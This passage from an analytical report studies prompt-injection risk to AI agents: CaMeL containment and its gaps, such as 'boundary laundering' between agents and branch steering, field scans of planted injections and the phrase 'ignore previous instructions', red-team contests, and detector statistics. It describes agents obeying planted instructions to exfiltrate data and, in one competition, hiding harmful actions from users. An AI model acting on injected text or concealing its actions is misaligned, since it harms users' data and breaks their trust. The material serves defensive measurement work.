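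CaMeL also trusts the user's prompt, and Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that it doesn't inspect the final answer. A hidden line in a PDF could therefore reappear in a summary as advice to forward the file to an outside address, and the reader might follow it. The software also doesn't fully match the design. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a finding by Garby and colleagues that the interpreter sometimes labels a value as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it.

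### A leak between protected agents

The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents on GPT-5.2 and protected each one with CaMeL, without data policies. One agent queried a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and an orchestrator passed work between them. The user asked the system to send a summary to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

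The database agent and the orchestrator followed their plans. But the orchestrator's request to the messaging agent included the summary, which contained the injection. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so its planner read the injection and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

The case also shows that counting risky agents one at a time can miss a risk. The database agent handled untrusted text and private data but couldn't send anything out, while the messaging agent could send messages but couldn't access the database. A company that checked them separately could report that neither had all three properties in Meta's rule, even though the connected system did. The company would need to count connected systems instead.

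Boundary laundering was rare in the larger test, which had 949 attack runs per model. The attack success rate across five models averaged 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. It fell to 0.0% with an extension that passes untrusted values between agents through a separate channel. An attacker who knew of the gap would presumably do better than 0.2%. No attack succeeded on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so its results aren't evidence for either design.

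### The cost in completed tasks

On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about managing industrial equipment, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, the drop was 13.4 points. Shumailov co-wrote both this paper and the original CaMeL paper, so the team had no obvious reason to exaggerate the drop. It may be larger in real use, because the tests had no data policies to block further actions.

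Most of the failures happened because the planner has to write the whole program before it receives any data. An ordinary agent that meets an unexpected login page can add a step, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches that its planner wrote in advance. Stronger models presumably plan for more of these cases.

The share of harmless tasks that CaMeL completes varies widely between tests. In Kashyap and colleagues' comparison, it completed 77%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, an adapted version of CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks that require the agent to change its plan along the way. Four older models each completed between 10% and 60% of these tasks without a defence, but none with CaMeL. No attacks succeeded with CaMeL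 either, but the same would be true of any control that blocks everything.

Part of that zero may come from the set-up. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on the same benchmark because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each group of tasks. The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Li and colleagues report that every AgentDyn task requires replanning, compared with only 6 of AgentDojo's 97. A fixed plan is enough for an agent that pays a named bill every month but probably not for a research assistant, so a company would need to know its own mix of tasks before using either result.

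### Cutting compliance or cutting access

Suppose ten injections a year reach an agent that handles customer data. The model complies with 5% of them, there is an 80% chance that a fooled agent can send the data out, and each leak costs $1 million. Multiplying these gives an expected harm of $400,000 a year. The table compares two improvements, first for this model and then for one that complies half the time.

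| | Model complies with 5% | Model complies with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $400,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Compliance halved | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Chance of sending data out cut to 4% | $20,000 | $200,000 |

Halving access has the same effect as halving compliance. Cutting access looks far better in this example mostly because the example cuts it by a factor of 20 and compliance by a factor of two. The argument for containment therefore depends on access being easier to cut by a large factor. This is often plausible, because a company controls its own permissions but not what attackers write.

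Containment also limits harm better when attackers improve. If the company halves compliance to 2.5% and an attacker then finds a phrasing that works half the time, expected harm rises from $200,000 to $4 million. If the company had instead cut the chance of sending to 4%, the same discovery would raise expected harm from $20,000 to $200,000, which is half the level before either improvement.

The 4% could be misleading, though. It is accurate if one session in 25 has an open route out and attackers can't tell which. But if every session has the same obscure route, an attacker who learns about it can use it every time. The chance of sending is then 100%, and even at 5% compliance the expected harm is $500,000, more than before the company restricted anything. A list of the remaining routes would be more useful to the company than the percentage.

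Restricting access also reduces how much work the agent completes. Suppose the agent's tasks would be worth $3 million a year if it completed them all, and containment lowers task success by 13.4 percentage points, as CaMeL did for the strongest models. The lost work costs about $400,000 a year. Containment avoids $380,000 of expected harm at 5% compliance, slightly less than it costs, and $3.8 million at 50%, far more than it costs. So even a company that prefers containment needs attack tests to learn roughly how often its model complies.

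### Permissions and approvals in daily use

Permissions are easy to count, but it is hard to judge how much harm each one allows. If the invoice agent's 30 unused permissions only let it read public calendars, removing them would raise its permission use from 25% to 100% without making it noticeably safer. A single permission can also allow both routine and seriously harmful actions. For example, an agent with permission to email payment reminders may also be able to email the customer list. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential can give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorized to take.

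Useful agents often need all three properties in Meta's rule. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. When approval is practical, protection depends on how carefully people review the requests.

Neither approval coverage nor the share of requests that people approve measures how often reviewers catch harmful requests. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 consequential actions, five of them harmful. A reviewer who rejects only those five approves 99.5%, and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. The 93% approval rate in Anthropic's data therefore doesn't by itself show that users are careless. A company could measure how well its reviewers do by planting harmful requests and counting how many they reject. In the data-leak example, reviewers who reject 90% of harmful requests would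 lower the chance that the data is sent from 80% to 8%, while reviewers who reject 10% would lower it only to 72%.

Tallam and Miller suggest asking for approval less often, so that people don't start approving by reflex. In their scheme, an agent can read public or openly labelled internal data freely, needs a quick confirmation to change the user's own files if untrusted data is involved, and needs multi-factor approval for anything irreversible or visible outside the company. This seems sensible, provided someone sorts the actions into these levels correctly.

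Software can at least check that a plan includes the approval step. CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, examines the whole plan before any tool runs. It can reject a plan that would disconnect a computer from the network without the incident-response team's approval, then have the planner repair it.

### Harm through permitted actions

An agent can also cause harm without exceeding any of its limits. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and describes an attack called branch steering. The attacker puts something deceptive on the screen, such as a fake button, so that the agent takes a dangerous path that its plan already contained. For example, under some plans the agent might pay a renewal fee if a web page shows that a subscription has expired. An attacker who can fake that notice can trigger the payment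 without changing the plan, so control-flow integrity doesn't prevent the attack.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that restricts how an agent chooses between branches and which details it can fill in. The paper lists "semantic effects", presumably including permitted messages with harmful content, among the remaining problems. Some requests also have no clear limit to enforce. Sequeira and Iqbal give the example of "pay the bill" when there are several invoices, and exclude such requests from Agent-Sentry's scope.

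Meta says its rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or against misinformation in its answers, which ranked near the top of OWASP's incident data. An agent that can only answer questions would look safe on all four containment measures, but people could still act on its wrong answers.

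## Which attackers should a measure stand for?

How often a model follows injected instructions depends on who writes them. A tester can replay the injections people use today, or hire skilled attackers, explain the defence to them and give them weeks to beat it. The replayed injections might succeed 1% of the time and the skilled attackers 95% against the same defence.

People who favour the replay argue that a company loses money only to the attackers it actually faces. People who favour measuring against skilled attackers follow the old computer security rule of assuming that the opponent knows how the system works. They worry about the adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence. A defence that stops only last year's attacks may fail soon after it becomes popular.

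### Planted text on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched pages from 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". More than half of the matches were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. Removing these left 12,075 real injections. The team found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387.

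Only the Common Crawl part gives a prevalence, about ten injections per million addresses. The injections came from 285 of the 24.8 million hosts searched.

Site operators had put 78.4% of the 15,387 injections on their own sites, so most of the people responsible weren't attackers in the usual sense. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, is an instruction for a visiting AI to return random numbers. About 4,100 injections were meant to keep AI crawlers away from personal data or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 to expose bots. Another 1,521 promoted a product, person or source, which could cost a user money. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or hidden instructions, and 157 contained commands, such as one to delete a database table. So at most 170 of the injections, or 1.1%, resemble the thefts and sabotage that most buyers of runtime protection have in mind.

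The team then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of these 5,200 runs (1.6%). The highest rate, 8%, came from small models that received the page as plain text. Plain text leaves out the page's markup, which often reveals that a passage was hidden from human readers.

The low rates for the fuller formats are partly misleading. When models received the complete server response, they followed only 0.2% of injections, but 25.8% of those runs ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model. Those failed runs produced no summary, so they aren't evidence that the models resisted the injections. The models also had no tools, so a model could count as following an injection just by answering in German.

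### Forty-three attacks on GitHub

GitHub is more dangerous for an agent, as the attack on Cline showed. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) examined 142.7 million issues (bug reports and requests), proposed code changes and comments. They looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to an agent. They used language models to narrow the candidates, then read the remaining 5,251 by hand.

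They found 2,281 hidden texts aimed at AI. Two-thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents, and only 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, about one in 3.3 million items. Reading the texts by hand mattered a great deal because the classifier had labelled 1,019 of the last 5,251 candidates as attacks.

Eleven of the 43 came from one account, which posted the same bait in its own projects to make visiting agents follow the account and endorse its work. Some of the other attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers favour for proving that an attack worked, though a real thief could use them too.

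The risk is much less even than an average of one in 3.3 million suggests. Nineteen of the attacks were in projects run by six large technology organisations, and 24 addressed a specific agent that the project used to sort reports, review code or run automated jobs. Google's Gemini command-line tool received four. GitHub numbers a project's items in sequence, and those four lie within a run of about 7,300, which makes the local rate roughly one in 1,800. The study found attacks in only 32 projects, so this rate overstates the danger for a typical project with an agent. The overall average understates that danger, because most of the 142.7 million items probably never reach a privileged agent.

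Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five current models, using imitation tools that recorded commands without running them. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast OpenAI model, carried out eight (19%), one of them only in part. A larger OpenAI model and three Claude models carried out none. The same 43 attacks might have caused eight incidents if every targeted agent had run on Luna, and perhaps none if every agent had run on one of the other four models.

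Each model had only one try at each attack, and the researchers had to approximate the projects' real set-ups. Some of the resistance also left the bug report unsorted, because Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 of the 43 runs. In six runs it gave no answer even after the researchers had removed the hidden text.

### Whether attacks are becoming more common

Google's threat-intelligence staff searched several monthly versions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. They looked for known phrases, used the company's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, search-engine tricks and attempts to keep AI crawlers away. They also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, which mostly looked like experiments by individual site owners. They saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers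 published in 2025.

The malicious category nevertheless grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would triple in a year. But Google published no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. A single site can also change such a figure substantially. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, one host carried 1,262 copies of one template.

The GitHub attacks show no clear trend. Without the eleven bait posts, Nakibly and Babo's complete record of new issues and proposed changes contains four attacks in June 2026, five in July, eight in August and four in September. The number of new items grew by 55% over those months, so the rate of attacks per item may have fallen slightly, but the counts are too small to tell.

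### What the scans could not see

All three studies undercount, for different reasons.

| Study | What it missed |
|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Pages behind a login; pages that show the injection only to AI agents; images; other languages and unfamiliar wording |
| Nakibly and Babo | Attacks in visible text; most comments; code and agents' instruction files; anything the classifiers overlooked |
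| Google | Most social media; pages that require a login or forbid crawling; uncommon wording |

The attack on Cline would not have counted in the GitHub study, because the attacker put the injection in the title of a bug report, where anyone could read it.

None of the studies covered private email or shared documents either. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes the risk to an assistant that draws on several such sources at once. Someone who wants a particular company's customer list has more reason to email its assistant than to plant text on a public page and hope the assistant visits. The attackers with the most to gain may therefore be using channels that outside researchers can't search.

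The rate of prompt injection varies widely by channel. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real resumes from the recruitment-software company hireEZ and found hidden injections in about 1%, around a thousand times the rate on the public web. Applicants know that software will probably read their resumes, and they gain directly if it ranks them higher.

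The comparison isn't quite fair, because more than 90% of these injections contained no instruction. Applicants had hidden extra skills or invented experience in tiny or white text. Under a definition that requires instructions, fewer than one resume in a thousand contained an injection, which could still be dozens of times the web rate. A search for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would have missed nearly all of the hidden text. Zhang and colleagues compared the text a person sees on the page with the text a computer extracts from the file, a method that works whatever the wording.

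### What determined attackers achieve

The best-known evidence for testing against stronger attackers is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They tuned automated attacks to each defence and ran a contest for human attackers with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences then failed over 90% of the time.

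Spotlighting, the defence that marks outside text as untrusted, let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks but more than 95% of the tuned ones. The attack success rate against a model that Meta researchers had trained to resist injections rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four filters still failed 71% of the time. The automated search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios that it and the human participants both tried, while the participants as a group succeeded in all of them.

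These rates are for an attacker with generous resources. In the filter tests, the attack program received the filter's confidence after each try, which a stranger attacking a company's email assistant normally wouldn't have. Nasr and colleagues also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to learn whether a defence could be beaten at all. Their results don't distinguish a defence that can be beaten in a minute from one that takes a day on expensive hardware. The hours of expert work that the UK AI Security Institute has measured would help make that distinction.

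The 12 defences relied on extra instructions, special training, filters or secret checks. None was a containment design like CaMeL, so a buyer can learn little from the results about how well strict permissions hold up. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Most of the planted text in the field studies probably fits that description.

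### A public competition

Public competitions test something in between. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one run by Gray Swan with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in scenarios that involved tools, coding or operating a computer. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and then gave the user an answer that concealed it. Of all attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models.

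An earlier competition was much larger but had a similar overall success rate. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 participants and over 62,000 successes, or roughly 3.4%. Participants tried to make the agents break their rules and did not have to hide the violations.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks. Participants saw the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers often lack. But the rates also average over beginners and abandoned drafts, so they can understate what the best participants could do. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios used for the main results. The second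 figure matters more to a company that faces one skilled attacker with time to spare.

Several successful attacks can exploit the same weakness, so the number of successes can overstate the number of weaknesses. The organisers removed exact duplicates, but an entry with one changed word still counted as new. One group of 63 nearly identical entries worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that in security testing generally, a large number of successful injections may be one attack repeated many times. Zorz also reports that training on more injections left some agents easier to hijack.

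Copying makes expert attacks more relevant to ordinary companies, though. Anyone can paste an attack into an email, even if it took a specialist to find it. The organisers took the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they worked between 44% and 81% of the time.

### This year's losses and next year's attacks

Google expects injections to grow in number and sophistication because the economics have changed for attackers. Attacks used to be difficult, and a hijacked assistant often couldn't reliably carry out a harmful action. Agents can now do more, which makes them more valuable targets, and criminals can use AI to automate their work.

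A market for such attacks seems to be forming. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes injection tools that people are developing and advertising on closed criminal forums, including some that would hide instructions in calendar invitations. An advertisement doesn't prove that a tool works or that anyone buys it, and Proofpoint has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells protection.

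Researchers also keep breaking products already on the market. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) covers four teams that broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Such demonstrations make it hard to argue that the expert results apply only to laboratory defences, although researchers choose targets for different reasons than thieves do.

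So a measure based only on attacks seen today could look good until shortly before it fails. The opposite mistake is to treat an expert's success rate as a forecast of this year's losses. Suppose an agent reads two million web pages a year and ten per million contain injections, so it meets 20 injections a year. If it obeys 1.6% of them, as the models did in Khodayari and colleagues' trials, the company can expect about one successful attack every three years. At a 95% success rate, it would expect 19 a year. But experts reached 95% with text they had tuned against a particular defence, whereas nobody has tuned the 20 injections on those web pages, most of which would probably ask for random numbers.

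Multiplying by 1.6% is also flawed because it covers only pranksters on the web and leaves out an attacker who writes one careful email to the company.

### Two scores, each for a named attacker

The existing results look less contradictory with the attacker written beside each one.

| Test | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Anyone who planted AI-directed text on a public page, usually without a particular agent in mind | 1.6% of runs |
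| Nakibly and Babo | Someone who hid an attack in a GitHub item, sometimes after studying the project | 19% on one model, 0% on four |
| Dziemian and colleagues | A volunteer who sees the conversation and can try again | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Nasr and colleagues | Experts who know the defence and have ample computing power | Over 90% for most of 12 defences |

The percentages can't be compared directly, because the competition's rates include thousands of failed drafts, while the GitHub study tested only finished attacks. So although Luna's 19% is higher than any rate in the competition, it doesn't show that GitHub's attackers were better than the competitors.

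A company could report two of these figures for its own system. The ordinary-attacker score would be the success rate of recent attacks collected from the channels the agent reads. The determined-attacker score would be the success rate of testers who know the defence and have a stated number of attempts or hours. Both scores need a date, because an attack that takes an expert today may be common next year. Dziemian and colleagues plan quarterly competitions partly for this reason.

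Expected harm then has two parts:

**expected harm = (ordinary attacks × success rate × average loss) + (determined attackers × success rate × average loss)**

In a hypothetical example, a company is choosing between a filter and a set of permission limits. It faces 1,000 ordinary attacks a year, and each success costs it $5,000. A determined attacker who succeeds costs it $1 million.

| | Filter | Permission limits |
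|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks that succeed | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Determined attackers who succeed | 95% | 20% |
| Expected harm per year, one determined attacker per century | $14,500 | $27,000 |
| Expected harm per year, one per decade | $100,000 | $45,000 |
| Expected harm per year, one per year | $955,000 | $225,000 |

The filter is better than the permission limits only if a determined attacker comes less often than about once in 37 years. Two managers could disagree over whether to expect one every year or every ten years and still agree to buy the permission limits.

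A single score would have hidden this. If 10% of the attacks in a test are expert ones, the filter lets through about 9.6% of all attacks and the permission limits about 2.5%. If only one attack in a thousand is expert, the filter lets through about 0.2% and the permission limits about 0.5%, so the filter looks better. The ranking depends on the mix of attacks the tester chooses, and a buyer who sees only the final percentage can't correct for that choice.

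Even when a report gives two scores, the determined-attacker score covers only the best attack the testers found, so a low figure may mean that they gave up too early. A vendor could also make the testers weaker than the label suggests, so the report should state how many hours they spent and what they knew alongside the score.

Neither score shows how many determined attackers will come, but the 43 attacks on GitHub give a little evidence. Nine of them named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had presumably read how the project set up its agent. At least one attacker also seems to have adapted, posting a request to a project's agent and then reposting it in a disguised form that could get past a filter.

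## What can be inferred when attacks are rare?

On GitHub, Nakibly and Babo found about one hidden attack per 3.3 million items. This low rate is good for projects that run agents there, but it makes their protection hard to judge. Most alarms will be false, and a short test may find no failures even if the protection often fails. Comparing protected companies with unprotected ones takes far more companies than most people would guess.

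### The share of alarms that are real

In 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out the first problem for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The calculation needs three numbers. The base rate b is the share of all items that are attacks, d is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f is the false alarm rate. Real alarms make up a share b × d of all items and false alarms a share (1 − b) × f. Bayes' rule divides the real alarms by all alarms:

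**share of alarms that are real = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)**

Axelsson imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. So b, the share of records that come from intrusions, is 20 in a million. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false alarm rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If the false alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real. The detection rate matters much less, because if it drops from 100% to 70% while the false alarm rate stays at 1 in 100,000, the share of real alarms only falls to 58%.

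Attacks on GitHub are much rarer than that, with about 3.32 million harmless items for each attack. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless items, which would look excellent on most benchmarks. It would raise about 3,320 false alarms for each attack, or about 3,350 for each attack it catches, because it misses one in a hundred. An analyst who spent two minutes on each alarm would work for about 112 hours to find one attack.

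Half of the alarms are real when b × d equals (1 − b) × f, which gives the false alarm rate the detector needs:

**f = d × b ÷ (1 − b)**

For GitHub, this is one false alarm in about 3.35 million harmless items. The same detector does much better where attacks are more common.

| Where the text comes from | Base rate | Share of alarms that are real if f = 0.1% | False alarm rate at which half are real |
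|---|---|---|---|
| All GitHub items studied | 1 in 3.3 million | 0.03% | 1 in 3.35 million |
| Public web addresses | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| The run of GitHub items with four attacks on Google's Gemini tool | 1 in 1,800 | 35% | 1 in 1,800 |
| Resumes | 1 in 100 | 91% | 1 in 100 |

The web and resume rates count all injections or hidden text, most of which were not attacks in the usual sense. The period for the Gemini rate was chosen in hindsight and covers only the time when attacks were found. Still, a project that attackers target could reasonably use a detector that would be useless for GitHub as a whole.

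Real detectors usually have higher false alarm rates than 0.1%. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that scored above 0.98 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. 89% of its alarms were correct when one item in ten was an attack, but only 7% were when one in a thousand was. Those figures imply a false alarm rate of about 1.3%. The rate rose to 31% on harmless prompts about security topics from public collections.

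Text that an agent's tools return can be even harder to classify. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen detectors on harmless tool outputs and found false alarm rates from zero to over 90%. One detector, PIGuard, labeled the message "Password updated." an injection with full confidence. It flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo, and since a task usually involves several outputs, these false alarms would have stopped about 60% of the tasks.

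### When false alarms are affordable

If most alarms are false, that is mainly a problem when people have to review them. When a filter drops a suspicious web page and the agent carries on with another, a false alarm rate of 0.1% means losing one harmless page in a thousand, however rare attacks are. The same evidence would not justify shutting down a payment system.

Operators can also limit which decisions they check. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that checking only high-value decisions can raise the base rate, and that a call back before a large transfer may justify more false alarms than blocking a routine call. Suppose one item in 1,000 leads an agent to propose a payment or a change of permissions, and every attack needs such an action. If the operator checks only these actions and the detector stays as accurate, the share of alarms that are real rises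 from 0.03% to about 23% on GitHub's figures. An attacker who can do damage through an unchecked action would still avoid detection.

Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring alarms if most were false, even when they had time to investigate them all. At the time, no one had tested this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that people stop trusting a device when half its alarms are false. Axelsson also mentions the old advice that intruders should try to get past an alarm system during working hours, because staff who are used to false alarms are less likely to react to one. Someone attacking an AI agent could create the false alarms by sending hundreds of harmless messages containing suspicious words, then send the real injection once the analysts had stopped checking alarms.

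An operator learns almost nothing from the absence of an alarm. At GitHub's attack rate, more than 99.9999% of items that raise no alarm are harmless, and this would also be true if the detector were switched off.

### What zero failures can show

The second limit concerns tests in which nothing goes wrong. If a guardrail's true false alarm rate is p, the chance that n independent harmless items produce no false alarm is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so:

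**upper 95% bound ≈ 3 ÷ n**

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and give it for samples of more than 30.

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) presents a guardrail that checks what an agent reads from services such as Gmail and Salesforce. It raised no false alarms in 110 harmless reads. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 110, or 2.7%. The paper reports this bound in its results, but its abstract gives only the 0.0% rate. A company whose agents make 100,000 reads a day could therefore get anywhere from zero to about 2,700 false alarms a day.

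The guardrail also raised one false alarm on 404 synthetic harmless items. With one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the upper bound on the false alarm rate is about 1.2%. This is lower than the bound from the test with no false alarms, because this test had almost four times as many items. However, the synthetic items may be easier than real ones.

A detector good enough for GitHub as a whole would raise at most one false alarm per 3.35 million items. Showing that a detector meets this standard would take about ten million harmless items without a false alarm. No benchmark is nearly that large. Liu's largest harmless set has 7,504 pieces of text, so a test on it could at best show a false alarm rate below 0.04%. An operator whose system reads 100,000 items a day would reach ten million in 100 days, and this test is practical because false alarms appear in the log. Missed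 attacks don't appear there, so the operator can't measure the detection rate the same way.

### Which n to use

The n in the formula should be the number of independent trials, which can be much smaller than the number of runs. Rassul and Rashid give an upper limit of 0.79% for AgentShield's false alarm rate, using a slightly more cautious formula. But the 485 runs without a false alarm were 97 tasks repeated five times. If a task that passes once always passes, there are only 97 independent trials, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3.1%. The right limit is probably between the two.

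The trials must also be ones in which a failure was possible. AgentShield faced a further set of attacks written to evade its traps, and none succeeded undetected in 429 runs on GPT-4o-mini. Dividing 3 by 429 would put the upper bound on its miss rate at 0.7%. But the model obeyed the attack in only 43 of those runs, and AgentShield had no successful attack to miss in the rest, so the bound is 3 divided by 43, or about 7%. GPT-5-mini obeyed none of the attacks, so the absence of evasions on that model isn't evidence that the traps work. On two open models, 7 of the 41 successful attacks got past AgentShield.

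The same care is necessary with a company's own record. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking of any zero count how thorough the search was, and how many people the researchers observed for how long. If a company has run 100 agents for a year without a known injection, the rule puts the upper bound at about 3% per agent per year. If it would have noticed only one injection in four, the bound is 12%:

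**upper 95% bound ≈ 3 ÷ (n × share of failures noticed)**

### The first positive

Using an upper bound in place of a best estimate can greatly change a conclusion when the base rate is also tiny. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a new screening test that had given no positive results in 13,000 newborns before it gave one for the baby daughter of one of the three. The disorder affects about 1 in 250,000. Her chance of having it was 100% if the test's false positive rate was zero, but only 1.7% if the rate was at its upper bound of 3 in 13,000.

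Smith and colleagues narrowed this range by adding what people knew about similar tests. Their main assumption was equivalent to having already seen one false positive in 1,000 tests. Adding the 13,000 clean results gave an estimated false positive rate of 1 in 14,000 and a 5.3% chance that the baby was ill. Follow-up tests showed that she was fine.

The same method works for the guardrail. A buyer who starts from the equivalent of one false alarm in 100 reads, then adds 110 clean reads, gets a rate of 1 in 210, or about 480 false alarms a day. A buyer who starts from one in 10 reads gets 1 in 120, or about 830 a day. Liu found a wide range of false alarm rates, so it is hard to say which starting point is better, but each buyer can at least state an assumption that others can dispute.

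*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds, although they seem cautious, can mislead when used in further calculations. A company that hired enough analysts to handle the upper bound of 2,700 false alarms a day would probably waste most of the money, so the bound is better for checking a vendor's claim than for planning a budget.

### A new attacker makes the interval obsolete

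All of these bounds assume that future items come from the same source as the test items. This assumption is fairly safe for harmless text, at least until a company connects its agent to a new service. Liu found that a detector called Horizon-Labs flagged none of 339 harmless outputs in AgentDojo, so the rule gives an upper bound of 0.9% on its false alarm rate. On a second benchmark, it flagged 0.7%.

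Attackers choose their attacks, so a detection rate measured on one set of attacks may not hold for another. Dingeto and Leeney trained a guardrail on attacks written by two Claude models. It caught 99.2% of 133 attacks from the same source that it had not seen in training (95% interval, 97.7% to 100%), but only 85.5% of 269 attacks written by an OpenAI model. The interval reasonably accounted for chance in drawing 133 attacks from one source, but changing the source had a much larger effect.

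If a guardrail blocks 1,000 attacks with no successes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate of similar attacks. The bound doesn't apply to a determined attacker who studies those failures and writes a new attack to exploit whatever the guardrail misses.

### How many organisations a comparison needs

The third limit applies to anyone who compares incidents in protected and unprotected organisations. Let p₁ be the share of unprotected organisations that have an incident in a year, and p₂ the share of protected ones. With n organisations in each group, chance moves the difference between the two shares by a typical amount called the standard error:

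**standard error = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n)**

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, researchers accept a difference as real if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of getting past that line, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Solving for n gives the number needed in each group:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

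A study needs about 2,300 organisations per group to detect that protection halves the yearly share of organisations that have an incident from 2% to 1%, but about 39,000 per group to detect a halving from 0.12% to 0.06%.

In both cases the researchers would expect about 47 incidents in the unprotected group and 23 in the protected one. They need about 70 incidents in total, so the rarer incidents are, the more organisations they must study. A smaller benefit is much harder to detect. If protection lowers the share of organisations with an incident from 2% to 1.6%, the study needs about 17,300 organisations per group and more than 600 incidents.

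If few organisations have the protection, a larger comparison group can help. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a drug-safety study, planned for 1,250 patients on the drug. If none of them had liver problems, the rule of three would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected some liver problems anyway, so they planned a comparison group of similar size and added 10,000 patients from another period to increase statistical power.

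To detect the fall from 2% to 1%, a study with eight unprotected organisations for each protected one would need about 970 protected organisations instead of 2,300, and about 7,750 unprotected ones. Using records from an earlier period for the unprotected group is riskier in security than in medicine, because attack methods change much more in three years than livers do. An earlier group may have had fewer incidents because fewer criminals were attacking agents.

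### Clusters and very large losses

The formula treats each organisation as a separate trial, but attacks tend to come in clusters. Nakibly and Babo found 2,281 hidden texts aimed at AI in only 435 projects, and a single account posted 11 of the 43 attacks. Companies can also share a supplier. If someone finds a message that gets past a popular filter, every company that uses it may have an incident in the same week.

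Statisticians account for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect:

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

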